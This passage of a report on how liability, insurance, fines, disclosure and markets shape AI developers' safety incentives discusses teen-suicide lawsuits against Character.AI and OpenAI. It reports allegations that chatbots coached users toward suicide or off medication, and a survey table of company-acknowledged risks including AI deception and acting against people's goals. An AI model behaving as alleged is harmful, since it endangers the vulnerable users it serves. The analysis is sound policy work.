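The two studies used different measures of quality and different groups of states, which may account for much of the disagreement. Insurance may be another reason. Most doctors have liability insurance, and their premiums depend more on their speciality and location than on their own record. A limit on damages therefore lowers premiums for everyone but barely changes what an individual doctor gains from taking more care. Shavell warned about this situation, in which the insurer cannot see careful behaviour or does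 not reward it. Hospitals may respond more strongly than doctors because they pay for a larger share of their own claims.

### When liability falls on the wrong firm

Victims look for a defendant who can pay, which may lead them to a company that had little control over the harm. In the 1980s, a small firm called Vitek made jaw implants that contained Teflon. Many failed and injured patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a tiny amount of material for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but it spent far more on its defense than it had earned from selling the material.

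DuPont and other suppliers responded by refusing to sell materials to companies that made permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies before and after this change. Implant patenting fell sharply. The suppliers' own patenting in these materials showed no significant change, since implants were a very small part of their market. In 1998, Congress passed a law to protect suppliers who had no part in designing or making an implant.

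Patents are an imperfect measure of useful innovation, and some of the lost implants might have been dangerous, but the study shows that liability can make firms abandon an activity instead of making it safer. A supplier that earns a few cents on each implant and might spend millions on lawyers will leave the market whatever precautions the manufacturer takes. Frontier developers usually have more influence over how others use their models than DuPont had over jaw implants, so they may have better ways to respond to liability. But like DuPont, a developer that releases a model's weights for free earns little from each user and cannot control what they build.

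### Whether product liability is worth its cost

Lawsuits themselves are also expensive. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued that for many widely sold products the costs of liability may exceed its benefits. Companies that sell unsafe products lose customers, and regulators already set safety standards, so liability may add little to safety. Many victims also have insurance that pays their medical bills. For each dollar that reaches a victim, about another dollar goes to legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of cars, small aircraft and childhood vaccines and found no good evidence that liability had made any of them safer.

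Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that Polinsky and Shavell had relied on thin evidence and had treated a lack of proof that liability works as proof that it does not. Customers and regulators also often learn about a dangerous product because someone sued. In their view, liability serves a purpose besides deterrence, which is to let people hold a company to account for wronging them. Someone who accepts that purpose may consider the legal expenses worthwhile even if liability prevents no accidents.

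In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi argues that liability could give companies the right incentive if damages matched the value of the safety they had neglected. He blames many of liability's bad effects on the courts and on jurors' biases.

DuPont's history supports Goldberg and Zipursky on one point. Regulators and the public knew next to nothing about PFOA until a lawsuit uncovered it, so neither regulation nor the market could have replaced liability. But Polinsky and Shavell were writing about products whose customers can learn of the danger and buy something else. DuPont's neighbours were not its customers, so they could not punish it by refusing to buy Teflon. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about liability therefore apply best to the everyday mistakes of AI products, and much less to a virus or cyberattack that harms outsiders, especially where no regulator has yet set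 a standard.

### The conditions in which liability worked

Firms' behavior changed most clearly when the law changed whether they stood to lose their own money. Pollution rose after parent companies gained protection from their subsidiaries' debts, and violations fell after small drillers in Texas had to buy cover. In both cases, the government could also trace the damage to a particular site and its operator.

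For liability to work, a firm had to be both identifiable and able to pay. DuPont could easily pay, but for decades nobody connected the illnesses to its plant. Before 2001, many small drillers had too little money for liability to matter, even though they were easy to identify. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a firm with almost no chance of being caught has almost no reason to take care, however rich it is.

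Compulsory cover solved the problem in Texas because the companies that provided it charged careless drillers more. Doctors' insurers hardly charge careless doctors more, and their cover seems to have weakened the deterrent. Insurers of AI developers would therefore need to judge each developer's tests and safeguards, and the law would have to require enough cover to pay for the harm a developer might cause.

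A developer as rich as Anthropic could pay for the damage from all but the largest disasters. For such a company, the size of its assets matters less than how likely victims are to be able to prove what its model did.

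## Lawsuits, insurance, fines and reputation: the incentives AI firms face now

A chatbot leaves a written record of what it told each user, so families who sue AI companies can show more about the cause of a death than DuPont's neighbours could about their illnesses. These lawsuits are the clearest case in which liability may have changed how AI products work. Insurers, regulators, investors and customers can also reward careful developers, but so far they have responded mostly to harms that were already visible.

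### Two lawsuits and the changes that followed

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after becoming deeply attached to one of its chatbots. Garcia alleged that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and responded inadequately when her son mentioned self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had hired them back.

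Character.AI argued that the right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025, the judge rejected that defence at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, which made strict liability possible. On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that the defendants had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. They did not disclose the terms, and no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

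Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines alleged that ChatGPT had isolated Adam from his family and coached him towards suicide. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. They could win on the strict liability claims without proving that OpenAI was careless.

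| When | Lawsuits | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces crisis-line messages and new protections for minors |
| December 2024 | Two families sue Character.AI in Texas | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls |
| May 2025 | The judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | |
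| September 2025 | | OpenAI announces parental controls on the 2nd and launches them on the 29th |
| October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia | OpenAI begins estimating ChatGPT users' ages so that it can restrict content for minors |

### Whether liability caused the changes

OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. It already knew about the danger, because Garcia's case against another developer had attracted wide attention ten months earlier. This suggests that a lawsuit affects the company it names much more than that company's competitors. If so, liability gives a developer little reason to learn from harm caused by another developer's product.

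But the companies faced other pressures at the same time. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. California passed a law on such chatbots in October. Two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own limits. OpenAI said it had begun some of its work on protections before announcing them.

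These pressures are hard to separate from the lawsuits, which helped to create them. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the cases prompted California politicians to pass new chatbot bills. Measuring the effect of liability would require a similar company that received the same publicity and faced the same politicians but had no reason to fear a lawsuit. No such company exists, so although the timing is consistent with liability having had an effect, the size of that effect is unknown.

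Most of the changes responded to harms that families had already described in court. Parental controls, for example, help only if the user is a minor. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion covering eight early suits against OpenAI. Five of the suits concerned deaths, and three of the people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors went further because it may also prevent harms to teenagers that nobody has yet identified.

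Later suits against OpenAI describe harms that the earlier changes may have missed. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say that 23 days before he died in April 2026, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life. They allege that nobody warned them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI's parental alerts, launched seven months before his death, work only if a parent and child have linked their accounts.

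Another family alleges that ChatGPT planned how their daughter Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, could stop taking her medication. She died in February 2026. Her parents point out that OpenAI's rulebook for its models made protecting copyrighted text a firm limit but gave its guidance on medical advice less authority, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. It has not yet answered the allegations in court.

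If the parents' account of the rulebook is right, OpenAI had anticipated harmful medical advice and chosen a weaker safeguard against it. Fear of lawsuits is one possible reason for the stricter rule on copyright. Publishers and authors can often prove copying, and American law lets them claim a set sum for each work without showing how much they lost. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books. But liability may not be the whole explanation, because refusing to reproduce a song is simpler than deciding which medical questions are safe to answer.

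### Where the cases stand

In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One judge can now handle their common questions. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families were still fighting the company there on 1 December. More than two years after Garcia sued, the lawsuits have produced settlements and early rulings but little guidance on how much a developer must pay.

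Several cases test whether a developer is liable to people who never used its product. Such liability would make developers pay for more of the harm their products do to others. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits, one for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and one for his mother's estate. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that the suit for his mother's estate, pending in state court, was not reason enough to dismiss the suit for Soelberg's. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

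A woman has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument, damages will stay low for crimes that users commit against strangers. Harm from a cyberattack or a virus would usually be a crime against strangers too.

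Chat records can make such cases easier to prove. In April 2026, a woman who said her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her asked a court to keep him off it. The judge agreed and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But the victims of an anonymous hacker wouldn't know whose records to request, and a developer that has released its model's weights has no logs of what people do with the copies.

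State governments are now suing OpenAI as well. Eight state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October, four months after a similar one from Florida (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were not. Their evidence includes OpenAI's promise of more computing power for safety research, which they say it broke. Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

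If the states win on this theory, a broken safety promise could become expensive. Developers might respond by keeping their promises or by making fewer of them. The claim about testing is more unusual because it concerns events before any product reached the public. It could lead developers to test more carefully, but a badly drafted ruling could also make them reluctant to run realistic tests of dangerous abilities.

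Character.AI will probably not survive to pay much more in damages. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Its assets and liabilities were each between $50 million and $100 million (The News International, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*). Two years earlier, Google had agreed to a licensing deal with the company worth $2.7 billion (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). The company is an example of the judgment-proof problem, since people who win damages from it now will have to share what is left with its other creditors. Some may be able to sue Google instead, but they would have to show that Google was also responsible.

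### How insurance could reward foresight

An insurer can charge careful developers less, require certain tests before it offers cover, or exclude dangers it considers uncontrolled. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes insurance as one of four ways markets could encourage safer AI. It cites the precedent of insurance against cyberattacks, where companies with poor security pay more or cannot get cover. It also describes owners of commercial buildings who responded to rising premiums with improvements such as new roofs.

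Insurers can use data from thousands of storms to estimate how a new roof affects losses, but they have few claims from which to estimate the effect of a capability evaluation. Tomei and colleagues list further obstacles, including uncertain law and the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. They also worry that many businesses depend on the same few models.

This shared dependence can make a risk uninsurable even when the average loss is small. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year through a fault in its AI. If the faults are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million a year on average, and very rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and the fault is in that model, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.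 It therefore needs up to fifty times as much in reserve.

Tomei and colleagues suggest that investors could take on some of this risk through catastrophe bonds. The investors lend money at a high interest rate and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes. For AI, someone would first have to define the disaster precisely and estimate its probability, the step developers themselves find hardest.

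### What insurers actually offer

Insurers have been limiting their exposure to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Berkley's proposed wording covered almost any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for the industry, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could choose to use from January 2026.

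When insurers exclude AI losses from a policy, the business that bought the AI bears them and may then demand a more reliable model. Exclusions do much less to protect outsiders. A developer with no insurance against a catastrophe has no insurer checking that it is prepared for one, and if the damage exceeds the developer's assets, the victims have nobody else to pay them.

Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, a start-up called Armilla began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard. These insurers examine a system before anyone is hurt, so they come closest to rewarding firms for anticipating risks. But they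 mostly cover errors that a business customer would notice and that happen often enough to produce data, such as a chatbot giving wrong information.

Little is known about how frontier developers are insured. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 6% of the $5 billion harm in the hypothetical case. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. A developer that pays its own claims keeps the full incentive to avoid them but loses the outside scrutiny of an insurer. Premiums don't appear to have changed how any frontier developer tests its models, though insurance contracts are private, so such a change could go unnoticed.

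### Fines compared with a month's delay

A regulator can punish a developer for skipping a test even if nothing goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

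Anthropic would have revenue of about $50 billion in 2026 if the fourth quarter matched the third, so the maximum fine in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion. That is more than five times the $280 million that a month's delay would cost under the earlier assumptions. But a manager will also consider how likely the fine is. Suppose the hypothetical $10 million of tests would delay a release by a month. Skipping them saves $290 million in testing and delay, and adds $5 million to the developer's expected liability. Even if any fine would be the maximum, the developer would expect to save money by skipping the tests unless it put the chance of being fined at 19% or more.

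If the tests caused no delay, skipping them would save only $5 million, and a one-in-300 chance of a fine would be enough to deter the developer. Fines of this size can therefore lead developers to run cheap, quick tests, but may not be enough to make them wait for slow ones. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. That threat may be stronger, because the developer would lose the sales it had hurried to make.

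American penalties for frontier developers are much lower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is about the cost of two and a half hours of delay in this example. Even if the state caught every developer that skipped a required test, the maximum penalty would be less than the $5 million a developer saves in the case without delay. The act may still have some effect through publicity, since it requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers.

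Privacy regulators have imposed some of the few fines on chatbot makers so far. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over its handling of personal data and its failure to check users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned, and challenged it in court. In 2025, the same authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, but neither fine was for failing to look for dangerous capabilities.

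### Audits and investigations

A high fine deters little if the regulator never learns that a developer skipped a test. Audits, which Illinois's SB 315 provides for, can make detection more likely. They can also inform insurers and customers, who may care about the result even where the fine is small. How useful audits are will depend on whether auditors can see unreleased models and internal records, and on who chooses and pays the auditors.

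An early version of California's SB 813 would have gone further by letting a developer certified by an approved private body use the certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. In the invented case, the developer expects to pay $10 million in damages without the tests and $5 million with them. If the tests also earned a certificate that defeated every claim, it would expect to pay nothing. The tests would then save it $10 million instead of $5 million, which equals what they cost.

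The developer would then have no financial reason to do more than the certificate required, even though the model would still have a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. Victims would also lose their compensation. Such a defence could make developers do less to anticipate risks where the standard was out of date or missed a new danger.

The main US federal investigation of frontier developers is an FTC inquiry that became public in September 2026. An official confirmed to Reuters that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It first obtains an order and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. In the short term, the inquiry is more likely to affect companies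 through the documents they must hand over, and the publicity if they have misled people, than through fines.

### Which risks large companies mention

Investors and customers can reward foresight only if they can see it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies say publicly about 24 AI risks. They included the 100 largest by market value on 15 December 2025 and 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. To estimate figures for all 1,000, they counted each randomly chosen company nine times, because it represented nine companies of similar rank.

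The researchers searched the companies' websites in early 2026 and invited 178 of the companies to correct the record, though only 16 replied. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. An AI model marked passages that acknowledged a risk, and people checked every result. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe a response.

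Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight percentage points. The table shows some of the results for the top 100.

| Risk | Companies among the largest 100 that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35 |
| Fraud and scams | 29 |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-replication | 4 |
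| AI acting against people's goals | 2 |
| Racing to release AI at the expense of safety | 0 |
| Concentration of power | 0 |

Saeri and colleagues compared these results with the judgements of the 272 experts in their earlier study. The risks that experts considered most severe were no more likely to appear in companies' documents than other risks. Companies mentioned a risk more often when experts thought their industry was vulnerable to it, as one would expect if companies mainly report what could hurt their own business. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged that AI might act against people's goals.

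The study cannot show which of these risks companies act on. Seventy-one of the top 100 reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was publicly traded when the researchers selected the companies.

Anthropic's prospectus, by contrast, warned of dangers that almost no company in the sample mentioned. Anthropic may be more candid, but the law on selling shares also gave it a reason to disclose them. Investors still learned more about the dangers than about how well Anthropic was controlling them.

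### The case for standardised disclosure

Saeri and colleagues want large companies to report on a common list of AI risks, with extra items for vulnerable industries and for companies with particular responsibility, such as developers. Each would also have to say which measure addresses which risk. At present, when companies disclose little, investors cannot tell which ones are careful. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international scheme, has included questions for companies about AI risk management since 2025, but even its revised version of May 2026 does not include one about which measures address which risks.

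The main evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from climate policy. After Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. But emissions are easier to compare than AI risks because everyone measures them in tonnes. A developer could report that it had tested for dangerous capabilities without revealing that it had spent two days on a test that needed two months.

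A developer that voluntarily discloses a danger when its competitors don't may frighten customers and give lawyers a document to quote in court. Requiring every company to answer the same questions would reduce that disadvantage. Some details, such as how to get past a safeguard, should go only to a regulator. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents confidentially, but outsiders can't use those reports to compare companies.

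### Share prices, customers and executive pay

Studies of share prices offer little evidence about frontier developers, since Anthropic has been listed only since November 2026 and OpenAI has no listed shares. Research on cyberattacks offers a rough comparison. In *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found that companies lost market value when attackers took customers' financial information. The losses were much larger than the direct costs of the attacks, apparently because investors expected the companies to lose customers or face further trouble.

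The best-known market reaction to an AI error came in February 2023, when Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot making a factual mistake about a telescope. Investors seem to have worried less about harm than about Google falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. A reaction like that encourages a company to check its advertisements, but may also encourage it to release its next model sooner.

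Business customers have a more direct interest in reliability. Tomei and colleagues describe how a cautious buyer might value an AI system:

value = expected return − λ × σ

Here σ measures how much the return could vary, and λ how much the buyer dislikes this variation. Suppose one system would earn the buyer $10 million on average, with a σ of $8 million. A better-tested system is more expensive and would earn $9 million on average, with a σ of $4 million. At λ = 0.5, the first is worth $6 million to the buyer and the second $7 million, so the buyer pays for the testing. At λ = 0.2, they are worth $8.4 million and $8.2 million, so the buyer chooses the less tested system. Tomei and colleagues think enthusiasm about AI lowers λ.

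The formula normally leaves out harm to outsiders, so even a cautious buyer has no reason to pay for tests that protect only other people. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI companies promise to cover their customers' legal costs without limit. These promises, which have mostly concerned copyright, raise the developer's share of the harm and give the customer less reason to investigate the product.

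Tying executives' pay to safety could give them a direct reason to care about it, and Microsoft has tried this with computer security. In 2024, after a government review blamed its poor security culture for a breach of American officials' email, Microsoft tied a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses to security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus and received about $5 million, roughly half of what he could have expected. But his total pay rose by 63% to $79 million, mostly because of share awards. When shares make up most of an executive's pay, a safety bonus is much smaller than the reward for growth. Microsoft also acted after a breach, so its example does not show that boards will reward managers for preventing kinds of harm that have never happened.

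### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

These incentives are strongest for frequent harms that people can trace to a product. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A company can measure a problem of that size, try a safeguard and see within months whether it helps, but nobody can test a safeguard against a catastrophe this way.

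| Incentive | Frequent, traceable harm | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Chat logs and similar cases help victims prove the cause | Damage may exceed the firm's assets, and no earlier case may exist |
| Insurance | Claims data let insurers reward precautions | Insurers exclude the risk or limit the cover |
| Fines for skipped tests | Can apply before anyone is hurt | Can also apply beforehand, if the rules cover the danger |
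| Customers and investors | Notice faults and bad publicity | Rarely see the precautions |
| Executive pay | Boards can count incidents each year | Years without a disaster reveal little |

Suppose a developer can afford only one of two $10 million safety projects. One would prevent 50 injuries a year, each causing $1 million of harm. The other would reduce the chance of a $50 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Both prevent $50 million of expected harm. If half of the injured people would win full compensation, the first project saves the developer $25 million. If victims of the disaster could recover only a tenth of their losses, the second saves it $5 million. The developer will choose to prevent the injuries, and stronger liability for injuries would give it even more reason to do so. For the disaster project to be funded as well, a regulator would have to require it or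 someone else would have to pay for it.
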